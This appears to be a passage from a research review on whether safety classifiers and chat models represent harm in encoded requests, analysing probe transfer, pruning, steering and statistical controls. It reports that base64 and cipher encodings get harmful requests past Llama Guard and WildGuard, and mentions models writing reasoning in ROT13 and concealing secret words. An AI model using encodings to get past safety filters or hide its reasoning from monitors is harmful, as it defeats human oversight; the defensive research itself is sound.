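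The model also probably doesn't rely on these directions to recognise harm. Erasing all 55 at five layers only moved the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 89% to 91%. If the model had needed the directions, that share should have fallen, as refusals did when Arditi and colleagues erased a single direction. Later layers may have restored the information, or the model may use other directions. Steering along the main direction did cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 94% to 50%, so a direction can influence a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't depend on it.

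Refusal may also have several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. However, steering along them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, so they have much the same effect.

If a model represents harm along several directions, an encoding might suppress the one that a plaintext probe uses and leave another intact. Researchers could check this by training a second probe after erasing the first one's direction, then applying both to encoded requests. If the second probe worked where the first failed, that would show that usable information had survived the encoding. They should also score the plaintext versions of the same requests, because a probe may do poorly on some kinds of harm even in plaintext.

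### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

None of these experiments intervened on a model while it read a cipher or base64. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* includes a base64 test, although the intervention changes the model's weights rather than its activations. The researchers wanted to find the weights that a model needs in order to produce harmful answers. They had a jailbroken copy of each model answer plaintext requests from AdvBench, then gave every weight W a score:

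I = W × (gradient of the loss with respect to W)

The loss is low when the model gives the harmful answer a high probability. If a weight W is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so setting W to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers averaged the scores over 412 answers and listed the weights with the most negative averages. They removed any weights important for everyday Alpaca instructions from the list and set the rest to zero, which changed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model's weights.

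The selection used no encoded text. The researchers then gave the original and pruned models 150 harmful requests from a different dataset, encoded in base64. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how willingly and specifically it helped with the request.

| Model | Answers scoring above 0.3, original model | Answers scoring above 0.3, pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 20.9% | 2.0% |
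| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17.8% | 3.1% |

This is a drop from about 30 answers to between three and five. So weights chosen for their role in answering plaintext requests also matter for answering base64 ones. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect in the plaintext tests, so the drop probably depends on which weights the researchers removed.

It is less clear how the pruning reduced harmful answers to base64 requests. The pruned models refuse more often in general, which may explain the drop. The researchers found that harmful answers to plaintext requests still fell sharply when refusals were disabled, but they did not try this with base64. The pruning may also have damaged the models' ability to decode base64, which none of the study's general benchmarks tests. Giving the pruned models harmless requests in base64 would help to rule out both possibilities.

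Even if the pruning removed only the ability to give harmful answers, the result would concern producing harm rather than recognising it. Once a model has decoded a request, it may compose the answer in much the same way whatever form the request took. The shared weights could be used only at that stage, so the result doesn't show that the model represents an encoded request like its plaintext while reading it.

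The study's other experiments also separate the two abilities. Pruned models could still mostly tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain what was wrong with the harmful ones, although they tended to refuse these tasks too, so the researchers supplied the opening words of the answers. The weights the researchers identified for recognition and explanation overlapped little with those for harmful answers.

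Recognition was tested only on plaintext requests, but the same method could be applied to encoded ones. One could remove the weights that a model needs to recognise plain harmful requests, then ask it whether base64 requests are harmful. If the model failed to recognise harmful requests in either form but could still decode base64, recognition in both forms would seem to depend on shared weights.

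### Steering tests on encoded requests

Direct steering tests on encoded requests are scarce. Zhao and colleagues ran theirs on plain requests.

*AlphaSteer* (2025) presents a method that steers the activations of harmful prompts towards refusal while leaving those of harmless prompts almost unchanged. In one example, the activation of a reworded jailbreak prompt lay on the boundary between the harmless and harmful groups. Steering moved it away from the harmless group, and the model refused. If this worked on a request written in cipher, it would show that steering can make a model refuse an encoded request, but the model might refuse without recognising that the request is harmful.

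Zhao and colleagues' question about harm would be a better measure. Researchers could ask a model this question about encoded harmful requests that it decodes correctly, then erase the plaintext harmfulness direction and ask again. If the answer changed from "Certainly" to "No" while the model could still write out the plaintext, its judgement of the encoded request would depend on a direction it also uses for plain requests. Adding the direction would be less informative, because adding enough of it might make a model call any request harmful, including harmless encoded ones.

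Asking the question may prompt the model to decode the request and consider its harm, so a positive result would not show that the model does this whenever it reads an encoded request.

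## Why a probe can fail on a request the model has understood

A plaintext probe can fail on encoded requests even if the model represents the harm in them. The probe checks one weighted sum, at one layer and token, against one threshold, and any of these choices can cause the failure. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the model has no shared representation of harm. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, finds that researchers in earlier work drew this kind of conclusion, taking low probe accuracy to mean that a property was missing from a model's activations or unusable.

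### Four failures that look the same

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. Harmless plaintext prompts sit at (0, 0) and harmful ones at (4, 0), so a probe that uses only the first number, with a threshold of 2, separates them perfectly. The table shows four possibilities for where the activations might end up when both sets of prompts are encoded. The AUROC counts ties as half.

| Case | Harmless, encoded | Harmful, encoded | Probe's AUROC | Harmful prompts flagged |
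|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | (−5, 3) | (−1, 3) | 1.0 | none |
| Rotated | (0, 0) | (0, 4) | 0.5 | none |
| Undecoded | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 0.5 | none |
| Misplaced, where the probe reads | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 0.5 | none |
| Misplaced, at another layer or token | (0, 3) | (4, 3) | 1.0 | all |

In the shifted case, the encoding adds (−5, 3) to every activation, so the gap between the two classes doesn't change. In the rotated case, the gap is as wide as before, but it lies along the second number, which the probe doesn't use. In the undecoded case, there is no gap, so no probe can work. In the misplaced case, the gap exists, but not in the activations the probe reads.

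A study that reported only how many harmful prompts the probe flagged would get the same result in all four cases, although the model has failed to separate the prompts in only one of them. The following measurements tell them apart:

1. Compute the AUROC of the unchanged probe. It is high only in the shifted case.
2. Refit the probe on encoded prompts at the same layer and token. This works in the rotated case and fails in the undecoded and misplaced cases.
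3. Train plaintext probes at other layers and tokens, and test each on encoded prompts at the same place. One of them should work in the misplaced case, and none in the undecoded case.

The third measurement can never fully establish that a request is undecoded, because there is always another place to check. Asking the model to write out the plaintext is a useful check. When Zhang and colleagues found no reliable probe signal for a cipher, they recorded the result as "unmeasured" rather than concluding that the model had decoded nothing.

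### A threshold in the wrong place

A shift is the easiest failure to correct. In the example, any threshold between −5 and −1 works, and one can set it from the scores of harmless prompts in the same encoding, as Zhang and colleagues did. This does not change the probe's direction, so the probe cannot learn patterns in the ciphertext.

Shifts can also go the other way. If the encoding had added (3, 3), the harmless prompts would score 3 and the harmful ones 7, and the original probe would flag everything. Detection would look perfect in an experiment that encoded only harmful prompts.

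The AUROC is just as misleading if the harmless prompts are in plaintext. In the shifted case, encoded harmful prompts score −1 and plain harmless ones score 0, so the AUROC is 0 even though the probe scores every encoded harmful prompt above every encoded harmless one. A shift the other way could give an AUROC of 1.0 even if the model could not read the encoded text at all. The cipher test by He, Sel and colleagues may have this problem if they encoded only the harmful conversations.

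Thresholds do fail this way on real activations, although the clearest evidence comes from changes of dataset and model rather than encodings. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest and set a threshold that caught 90% of its harmful prompts. On the same four base models, that threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals. The probes still ranked those prompts above ordinary Alpaca instructions, with AUROCs of 0.944 to 0.998. But the threshold was not the only problem, because the probes were much worse at ranking the harmful OR-Bench prompts above harmless prompts that merely sound harmful, with AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840.

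Moving the probes to another model raised some scores. Tsatsos applied them to distilled models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the same base models on text from a stronger reasoning model. At the probes' default threshold, false alarms on OR-Bench prompts, which sound harmful but are harmless, rose from 29–42% to 38–68%. The AUROC on OR-Bench changed by only −0.015 to +0.042, so the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before.

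A probe can also have a high AUROC but detect almost nothing at a threshold that is correct for ordinary prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, trained linear probes on 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts, then set each threshold to flag about 5% of real users' harmless prompts. One family of jailbreaks they tested adds a string of optimised characters to a request. On Llama-2, the probe had an AUROC of 0.882 for this family but caught only 0.2% of the prompts, which typically scored above most ordinary prompts but below the top 5%. On Llama-3, the probe caught none of them, and its AUROC was only 0.586, so it had largely failed to rank them above ordinary prompts.

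When scores bunch together like this, a small change in the threshold can reverse the result. For another detector in the same study, raising the false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection of that family from 11% to 100%. The study can't show how much the optimised characters alone lowered the scores, because its harmless prompts did not contain them. Measuring that would require harmless requests with the same kind of string attached.

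Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore detection. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probes on models they weren't trained on. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the probes caught 82.0% of harmful BeaverTails examples on the same model but 55.4% on a different one, and a calibration step raised this only to 63.5%. Fixing the false-alarm rate already corrects for a uniform shift in scores, so the probes must have become worse at ranking harmful examples above the highest-scoring harmless ones.

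### A direction that has turned

The rotated case in the example is extreme, because the direction turns by a full 90 degrees and leaves the probe with nothing to measure. Smaller turns do much less damage. If the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes are also equally spread in every direction, turning the line between them by an angle θ away from the probe's direction multiplies d by cos θ.

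A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 has a d of about 2.33. A turn of 30 degrees multiplies d by 0.87 and lowers the AUROC only to 0.92. The AUROC falls to 0.79 after a turn of 60 degrees and to 0.61 after 80 degrees. A probe with a fixed threshold can fail after a smaller turn. In the two-number example, a turn of 60 degrees moves the harmful prompts from (4, 0) to about (2, 3.5), right at the threshold, and any larger turn makes the probe miss them all.

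Tsatsos measured such turns in real models and found that the direction from harmless to harmful prompts turned by 30.5 to 35.1 degrees in the distilled models and by 17.1 to 33.6 degrees in the instruction-tuned ones. On XSTest, the AUROC of the transferred probes changed by at most 0.011 in the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 in the instruction-tuned ones.

For the distilled models, the cosine rule predicts that the probes keep 82% to 86% of the separation between the classes, but they kept 88% to 98%. One possible reason is that movement at right angles to a probe's direction doesn't affect its scores. If harmful prompts moved from (4, 0) to (4, 2.3), the line between the classes would turn by 30 degrees, but the first number would still be 4 and the probe's scores would not change. Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory because it rests on four models.

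Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to harm, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation turned these about as much as it turned the harm direction, so the turning was not specific to harm. The angle between two models' harm directions was a poor guide to whether a probe would still work, and testing the probe directly was more informative.

Fine-tuning is only an analogy for encoding, because encoding changes nearly every token of the text rather than the model. It could rotate the direction much further or hardly at all. One could measure the rotation by computing the difference of means separately for plaintext and encoded versions of the same requests, then taking the angle between the two. But an angle near 90 degrees would be hard to interpret, because two unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are almost always close to perpendicular. One would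 expect a similar angle if the model had decoded nothing and the encoded difference were mostly noise.

Probes can also get worse at ranking texts when the style changes, even without any encoding. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes were trained on textbook-style medical questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Their AUROC was 0.095 lower on average for questions in three other styles. The drop doesn't show whether the model represented the relevant information along a different direction or more weakly.

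Plain and encoded requests can share a feature even when a rotation ruins the ranking. Suppose a third number is 1 for harmful requests in either form and 0 for harmless ones. Plain harmful requests are then at (4, 0, 1) and encoded ones at (0, 4, 1). A difference-of-means probe trained on plaintext has the direction (4, 0, 1), so it gives encoded harmful requests a score of 1 and encoded harmless ones a score of 0. The probe multiplies the first number by 4 and the shared third number by only 1, so ordinary variation in the first number would easily hide that gap.

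### What a refitted probe can and cannot establish

If the unchanged probe fails and a refitted one succeeds, rotation may be the reason. But the refitted probe could also be using patterns in the ciphertext unrelated to meaning, which is why Zhang and colleagues avoided refitting.

Belinkov also describes how a successful probe can mislead by memorising its training labels. To detect this, some researchers train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. If a probe scored 95% with real labels and 90% with random ones, the 5-point difference would suggest that most of its success came from memorising. Belinkov notes that this control suits properties of single words and is harder to apply to whole sentences. For requests, testing the probe on held-out examples is probably the better check.

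Several studies in the review also found usable information in randomised versions of a model, much as Maruyama and Pace did in an almost untrained one. A refitted probe therefore needs a baseline, such as the same probe on a model that can't read the encoding. Even if the probe clearly beats the baseline, the model may not use the information. In one experiment Belinkov describes, probes could predict a property of sentences from a model's activations even though the property had been useless for the model's task.

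A powerful enough classifier makes the ambiguity worse, because it could detect harm that the model never represented. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, and gives an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from them. This holds even for base64 requests in a model that can't read base64, so the undecoded case in the example is a simplification. The activations still contain the full encoded text, which the classifier could recover, decode and judge.

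Researchers disagree about how complex probes should be, and Belinkov cites one argument that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of the information in a model's activations. That estimate would be of little use for encoded requests, because the activations nearly always contain the information in some form. The probe needs to test whether the model has made the harm easy to read. A linear probe is a reasonable choice for this, since it can't do much decoding of its own.

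A refitted probe is more informative if researchers also test it on plaintext. If a probe trained only on base64 ranks plain requests correctly, it can't be relying on base64 character patterns, though it might still be using a cue that survives encoding, such as length. If it fails, that doesn't show whether the model understood the encoded requests. In the rotated case, the probe would read the second number, which is 0 for all the plain requests, so it would do no better than chance even though the model had understood both forms.

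### The layers where decoding takes place

The misplaced case is plausible because models put damaged words back together gradually. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that are normally a single token into two to five pieces, then checked which vocabulary entry was closest to the activation at each word's last piece. On Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the closest entry was rarely the original word in the first few layers. At layer 15 it was the original word more than 80% of the time, and after that the rate fell. For words with a typo, the rate peaked near the same layer at about 40%.

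Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the later layers move on to predicting the next token. The decline is a reason not to rely on the last layer, where Wang and colleagues mostly read activations. It doesn't prove that a probe would fail in the later layers, because an activation can still contain information about a word it no longer resembles. The best layer also varied from word to word. The model recovered 93% of the split words and 66% of the misspelt ones in at least one layer, but fewer in any single layer.

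Undoing a letter cipher probably takes more steps than joining the pieces of a word, because the model needs to know which letters each token contains. According to *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), the vectors that enter the first layer do not directly encode all of a token's characters, and later layers gradually recover them. The model might therefore be able to reverse the substitution in tokens of several letters only partway through its layers. The middle layers also seem to matter most for repairing typos. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) found that neurons in these layers do the core of the repair using the wider context, while neurons in early or late layers can fix typos from nearby text.

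The most direct evidence on a cipher comes from *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, in which Fang and Marks fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT13 and its answers in English. They then gave it 50 questions that each required it to identify a person and a US state. At each encoded word, they translated the activations of every layer into the most likely vocabulary token. The English word was easiest to recover at around layer 58 of 80, and the translations at layer 40 were much worse.

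They also ran, in effect, a transfer test from plaintext to ROT13. For a name such as Sally Ride, they recorded the activation at the end of the name in plaintext and subtracted activations for random words to get a direction. The model's activations were most similar to this direction where its encoded reasoning mentioned the same person or state. This worked best at around layer 20, far from the layer where the English words were easiest to recover. The right layer for a probe therefore depends on the method as well as the model, and the layer that gives the most readable translation may be poor for detecting a concept.

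These concepts were people and places rather than harm, and the model was writing in cipher, so it presumably had the English word available before encoding it. Fang and Marks also caution that their fine-tuning was light and used encoded copies of the original model's reasoning, so it may have preserved much of that model's internal representation. A model that developed its own code might represent it quite differently.

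The usual search for a misplaced signal could also fail because decoding delays the signal. If the model needs ten extra layers to decode a request, its representation at layer 25 might resemble that of the plaintext at layer 15. A probe trained on plaintext and tested on the encoded request at the same layer would then be tested on a different stage of processing from the one it was trained on. A simple check would be to apply each layer's plaintext probe to the encoded request's representations at later layers.

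### Decoding while reading or while writing

A probe at the end of a request will also fail if the model decodes the text only as it writes out the plaintext. Attention gives the model access to the ciphertext as it generates each token, so it could decode one word at a time and represent the meaning of the whole request only once it has written the plaintext.

Models do some decoding while they read. For surface changes such as invisible characters between letters, Zhang and colleagues found a usable signal before the classifiers they studied had produced any output. The evidence is weaker for substitutions that a model has to work out for itself. When Fang and colleagues replaced words consistently throughout a prompt, the deeper layers of Llama-3.1-8B increasingly favoured the replacement over the original word as the model saw more examples. This trend did not appear when the replacements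 were inconsistent. This suggests that the model had learned which replacement to expect, though not necessarily that it represented the original meaning. It also suggests that a model reading an unfamiliar cipher might decode the end of a long request better than the beginning.

Models can also hold information in their activations before they write anything about it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. A tool that describes activations in ordinary language named the correct word for 12% to 25% of the prompt tokens examined, depending on the model. It named another model's secret word for at most 3%. These models had learned the word in training and did not have to decode it, so the result is only a reason to examine activations from the prompt as well as the reply.

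For base64 and letter ciphers, one could apply a probe trained on plain requests to every token of the encoded request, the formatting tokens and the reply. A signal that appeared only after the model had written out the plaintext would be weak evidence of a shared representation, because the probe would then be reading ordinary text. A better test would add neutral tokens after the request, as David and colleagues did for typos, to give the model more positions at which to process the request without writing any of it down. If the probe worked at those tokens but not at the end of the request, the model would have decoded the request before replying, and the original probe position would have been too early.

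## Nineteen encodings tested with controls for length, chance and memory

A transfer test can also go wrong in the opposite way, when a probe seems to detect harm in requests the model never decoded. Zhang and colleagues made this mistake in an early analysis for *Unread or Unenforced?*, and much of the paper explains how they found it.

They wanted to know why safety classifiers let encoded harmful requests through. A classifier might never represent the harm, or it might represent the harm and still label the request safe. Training on verdicts could correct the second failure but not the first. Most of their early evidence for the second failure disappeared when they added controls. Before then, probes had seemed to find harm in most encodings, while the classifiers blocked almost no ciphers.

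### The experiment

The requests came from JailbreakBench, which contains 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. Because the topics match, a probe can't easily succeed by detecting a dangerous subject. Zhang and colleagues encoded all 200 requests in 19 ways: twelve byte and character ciphers, two changes of order and five surface changes. They gave the requests to two open classifiers, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion).

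They trained a logistic regression probe on the activations for the unwrapped plaintext requests and tested it unchanged on the encoded ones. They did this at every layer for two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt. That makes 64 probes for each encoding, and the reported AUROC is the highest of the 64.

Small errors in preparing the text can ruin such a test. Both classifiers' prompt formats already include a token that marks the beginning of the text, and a tokenizer may add a second one, which shifts every position by one. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a probe on a Mistral model did no better than chance (AUROC 0.534) with the duplicate token, and its score changed when the researchers removed it. Zhang and colleagues turned off the automatic token to avoid this duplication.

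They also needed a measure of decoding ability independent of the probe. A safety classifier can only give verdicts, so they tested the chat models the two classifiers are based on, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. If a chat model never wrote out the plaintext of an encoding, they assumed that its classifier could not decode it either. Under that assumption, a probe that seems to work on such an encoding is a false positive.

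The table shows how many encodings passed as Zhang and colleagues added each control to the ones above it.

| Control | Llama Guard 3, passed | Of these, undecodable | WildGuard, passed | Of these, undecodable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with shuffled labels | 17 | at least 10 | 12 | at least 7 |
| Shuffling only among requests of similar length | 6 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Comparison with scores on undecodable encodings | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
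| Testing on held-out items | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

### Chance and length

Shuffling the labels tests whether a score could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels "harmful" and "harmless" among the encoded requests, recomputed the best AUROC of the 64 probes, and repeated this 200 times. An encoding passed if fewer than ten of the shuffles scored at least as high as the real labels. Each shuffled score is also the best of 64, so the test accounts for choosing the best layer and position.

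This standard test is far too lenient here. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could decode only seven of the encodings, so at least ten of the 17 that passed were false positives. Shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the text, including links unrelated to harm. Passing the test therefore shows only that a probe responds to some difference between the two classes, which may not be harm.

One such difference is length. The harmful requests average 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8, and ranking the requests by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.654. Encoding doesn't remove this difference. In base64, for example, a request of 86 characters becomes 116 characters and one of 74 becomes 100. A probe that responded only to length would therefore beat most random shuffles even if the model could not read the encoded text.

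To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues sorted the requests into ten groups by length and shuffled the labels only within each group. The shuffled labels are still linked to length, because a group of long requests keeps its larger share of "harmful" labels. A probe that uses length alone does about as well on these labels as on the real ones, so the encoding fails the test. This control ruled out eleven encodings on Llama Guard and five on WildGuard.

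Look-alike letters roughly quadruple the number of tokens per character, but they lengthen all the requests by a similar factor, so ranking requests by token count gives almost the same AUROC as ranking them by character count. *Refusal without Discrimination* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), another version of *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, reports an AUROC of 0.647 to 0.651 for token count on the same requests.

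Another approach is to match lengths before training. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes meant to detect whether a prompt is a test of the model or an ordinary request. The test questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ordinary requests 113, so Devbunova selected ordinary requests with the same spread of lengths as the test questions. This prevents a probe from learning about length, but it needs a large pool of prompts. JailbreakBench has only 100 of each kind, so shuffling within groups is more practical.

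### The Caesar shift that seemed to work

After the length control, one of the two Caesar shifts still passed on Llama Guard. The real labels gave a better result than any of the 200 shuffles. The probe appeared to detect harm in 77 of the 100 harmful requests, and Llama Guard had blocked none of them. This was the largest effect in the first analysis, and Zhang and colleagues originally built the study around it. It looked like clear evidence that a classifier could recognise harm in enciphered text and still fail to block it.

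However, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could not decode any requests in that cipher, so the probe was probably responding to surface features of the text. With three ciphers on WildGuard, 66% to 76% of requests likewise seemed to be decoded but not blocked, although Mistral could not decode any of them.

The counting method makes this kind of error look important. Zhang and colleagues count a request as decoded if its probe score exceeds those of 75% of the harmless requests in the same encoding. A probe that scored requests at random would therefore count 25 of the 100 harmful ones as decoded. If the classifier blocks nothing, all 25 count as harm that it recognised but did not block. Probe errors therefore inflate this count most for the encodings that a classifier blocks least.

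To find out how well the probe scores when there is nothing to detect, Zhang and colleagues collected its AUROCs on the undecodable encodings, 12 for Llama Guard and 14 for WildGuard. They set a floor for each model at the mean plus two standard deviations, which in the final analysis was 0.707 for Llama Guard and 0.661 for WildGuard. An AUROC of up to about 0.7 in a test like this is therefore weak evidence that a model has decoded anything.

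The floor is a less independent check than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues set it using the encodings that the base model cannot decode and then exclude those encodings, so an undecodable encoding cannot pass. The Caesar shift would apparently have passed by a few thousandths on its score alone, but it was excluded because the base model failed to decode it. The floor is more useful for encodings that a model can sometimes decode. On Llama Guard, it also removed the encoding that stacks accents on letters.

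The choice of two standard deviations matters too. On Llama Guard, the same encodings would pass at any multiplier from 2.11 to 3.44, but two is just below that range. On WildGuard, the range is 1.58 to 2.12, which includes two. Zhang and colleagues report these ranges to show how close some of the results are.

### How a probe can remember requests

The remaining problem was memory, since the encoded test requests were copies of the plaintext requests used to train the probe.

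Suppose there are four requests, A and B harmful and C and D harmless, and each activation has one number per request. The activation for A is (1, 0, 0, 0), for B (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. These activations identify the request but contain no information about harm. A difference-of-means probe trained on them can still separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones by memorising their labels. Its direction is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which gives A and B a score of 0.5 and C and D a score of −0.5.

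Suppose the model decodes the encoded requests imperfectly, so that A becomes (0.8, 0, 0, 0) and the others shrink in the same way. The probe scores A and B at 0.4 and C and D at −0.4, and its AUROC is 1.0. If the model decodes nothing, all four activations might be the same, which would give an AUROC of 0.5. The probe therefore works only when the model decodes the requests, as a probe for harm would.

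Testing on held-out items reveals the problem. A probe trained only on A and C has the direction (1, 0, −1, 0). It scores the encoded versions of B and D, the held-out items, as 0, so it cannot tell them apart.

A probe on real activations can memorise requests in the same way. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the requests in half at random, trained the probe on the plaintext of one half, and tested it on the encoded versions of the other half. They averaged the results over 200 splits. Their highest AUROC, for look-alike letters on Llama Guard, fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

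For comparison, a probe trained on some plaintext requests and tested on others had an AUROC of 0.935. The original score of 0.985 should have been a warning sign, because a plaintext probe should not do better on encoded requests than on new plaintext ones. The corrected scores suggest that the encoding weakens the signal but preserves most of it.

Halving the training set could also have lowered the score. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues tested each new probe on encoded versions of both the requests it had been trained on and the held-out ones. The training set was the same in both cases, so any difference had to come from having seen the requests. On seven combinations of classifier and surface change, the AUROC was 0.147 to 0.238 higher for requests the probe had seen. On the undecodable encodings, the difference was between −0.011 and 0.048.

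The floor did not reveal this problem because it came from encodings the model cannot decode, where the probe has almost nothing to recognise, and Zhang and colleagues applied it to encodings the model can decode, where memory helps most. Using held-out items changed the floors by only 0.003 and 0.020, but it lowered scores by 0.04 to 0.20 for the encodings that had passed.

Most of those encodings still passed. The exception was the wide letters used in East Asian typesetting, which scored 0.706 on Llama Guard against a floor of 0.707. That miss would mean little alone, since it was narrow and the score ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 across splits. But the wide letters also scored lower than the Caesar shift, which the base model could not decode at all.

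### The withdrawn result on chat models

The same problem invalidated a more ambitious result in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. Zhang and colleagues trained harmfulness probes on plaintext activations from four chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Tülu-3-8B and Mistral-7B. On all four models, the probes separated encoded harmful requests from encoded harmless ones almost perfectly. Without that problem, this would have been strong evidence that a model represents harm the same way in plain and encoded requests.

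On every model, the AUROC was lower for held-out items (0.618 to 0.811) than for held-out plaintext requests. With training sets of the same size, the probes scored 0.19 to 0.38 higher on requests they had been trained on. Zhang and colleagues withdrew the result.

The lower scores suggest that encoding weakens the representation of harm, rather than leaving it intact but unused. Zhang and colleagues do not claim this, because they had only 100 requests of each kind. Another of their probes, intended to show whether a model recognised harm, passed for encodings that the model could not read and failed for ones that it could, and they could not explain why. At most, one can conclude that the near-perfect transfer was mostly memory. The upper end of the new range is still consistent with a real but weaker signal.

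This error can affect any transfer test that encodes its own training requests. It is easy to avoid by keeping each request's encoded copies on the same side of the train-test split as its plaintext.

### Related items in other probe studies

Splitting related items between the training and test sets can lower or raise a probe's score, depending on whether their labels match. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used a dataset in which each question appears twice, once with a conflict between the supplied text and the model's memory and once without. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. The two were nearly identical but had opposite labels, so the probe's accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, far worse than guessing. Keeping each pair in the same set raised it to 56%. An encoded request has the same label as its plaintext, so in a transfer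 test, splitting the two raises the score.

Grouping related items sometimes makes hardly any difference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect errors in written reasoning, using several variants of each problem. Keeping all the variants of a problem on the same side of the split changed the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.996 on one model and from 0.995 to 0.992 on another, so those probes evidently did not depend on remembering problems. Researchers can't tell in advance whether grouping will matter, so they need to measure its effect each time.

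The most extreme case comes from *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), which looked for signs that a model had memorised a text. A probe trained to separate one memorised text from one altered text was perfectly accurate on every model, but only because it had learned the tokens in the two texts. The researchers instead held out each text and its altered version in turn and tested the probe on that pair. Zhang and colleagues used a similar split but held out half of the requests at a time.

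### Encodings that passed every control

Three encodings passed on both classifiers: look-alike letters, invisible zero-width characters between the letters, and reversed word order. Reversed word order is only a control because it leaves the words intact. The table shows how many harmful requests each classifier blocked and how many seemed to be decoded but not blocked. The brackets give the range that covers 95% of the random splits. The last column shows how many requests the classifier let through, divided by four, for a comparison explained below.

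| Classifier and encoding | Blocked, per 100 | Read as harmful but not blocked, per 100 | A quarter of those not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, look-alike letters | 92 | 3.3 (0–8) | 2.0 |
| Llama Guard 3, invisible characters | 83 | 8.1 (2–16) | 4.3 |
| Llama Guard 3, reversed words | 65 | 5.0 (0–14) | 8.8 |
| WildGuard, look-alike letters | 75 | 4.1 (0–10) | 6.3 |
| WildGuard, invisible characters | 71 | 6.8 (2–14) | 7.3 |
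| WildGuard, reversed words | 73 | 2.7 (0–8) | 6.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that both classifiers sometimes represent harm in requests with invisible characters and still return "safe", in about 8 and 7 cases per 100. Before they held items out, the counts were 17 and 23. They treat the new counts as lower bounds, because a probe that has not memorised the requests misses more of them. Invisible characters are the only encoding for which the range excludes zero on either classifier.

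These counts should be compared with what chance would give, not with zero. The threshold lets a quarter of harmless requests count as harmful, so a probe that could not tell harmful requests from harmless ones would still flag about a quarter of the harmful requests that a classifier let through. WildGuard let through 29 requests with invisible characters, so chance would give 7.3, slightly more than the 6.8 that the probe found. The WildGuard count is therefore no evidence that the probe detected harm in those requests. The Llama Guard result is better, since the probe found 8.1 and chance would give 4.3, but the difference is small with only 17 unblocked requests.

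This does not affect the AUROCs, which for invisible characters were 0.767 on Llama Guard and 0.772 on WildGuard. Both are above their floors, so the activations probably contain some of the information that separates harmful from harmless plaintext. The evidence for a shared signal across these surface changes is stronger than the evidence that a classifier detected harm without flagging it. The shared signal is still modest, because the scores that passed were only 0.052 to 0.139 above their floors.

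The pattern partly supports the view that a probe works once the model can decode the request. The base model could at least sometimes decode every encoding that passed. But of the seven encodings that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could decode to some extent, only three passed on Llama Guard. The other four might have failed because the model decoded them too rarely, because the signal had moved or weakened, or because 200 requests were too few to detect it.

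### Base64 and the ciphers

None of the twelve ciphers, which include base64, ROT13 and Morse code, passed on either classifier. Zhang and colleagues record these results as "unmeasured" rather than "not decoded" because the information could be at another layer or position, or in a form that a linear probe cannot use.

The base models could not write out most of these ciphers, which is a reason to doubt that the classifiers decoded them. But that evidence comes from the models' answers, and the probe results don't add to it. A classifier might also recognise a few words in a text that it could not write out in full. This study is therefore not evidence that harm in base64 is represented differently from harm in plaintext, or that it isn't represented at all.

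The software for *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* originally recorded "false" whenever it had no reliable probe result, so encodings that the probe could not measure looked like encodings that the model had not decoded. Zhang and colleagues found that this default had produced a whole group of results, and they changed the software to leave such entries blank.

The classifiers' verdicts cannot settle the question. Llama Guard blocked two of the 100 harmful requests in ROT13 and none in the other eleven ciphers, while WildGuard blocked none in any of the twelve. This suggests that neither classifier simply blocks text that looks encoded, because base64 would then be an obvious target.

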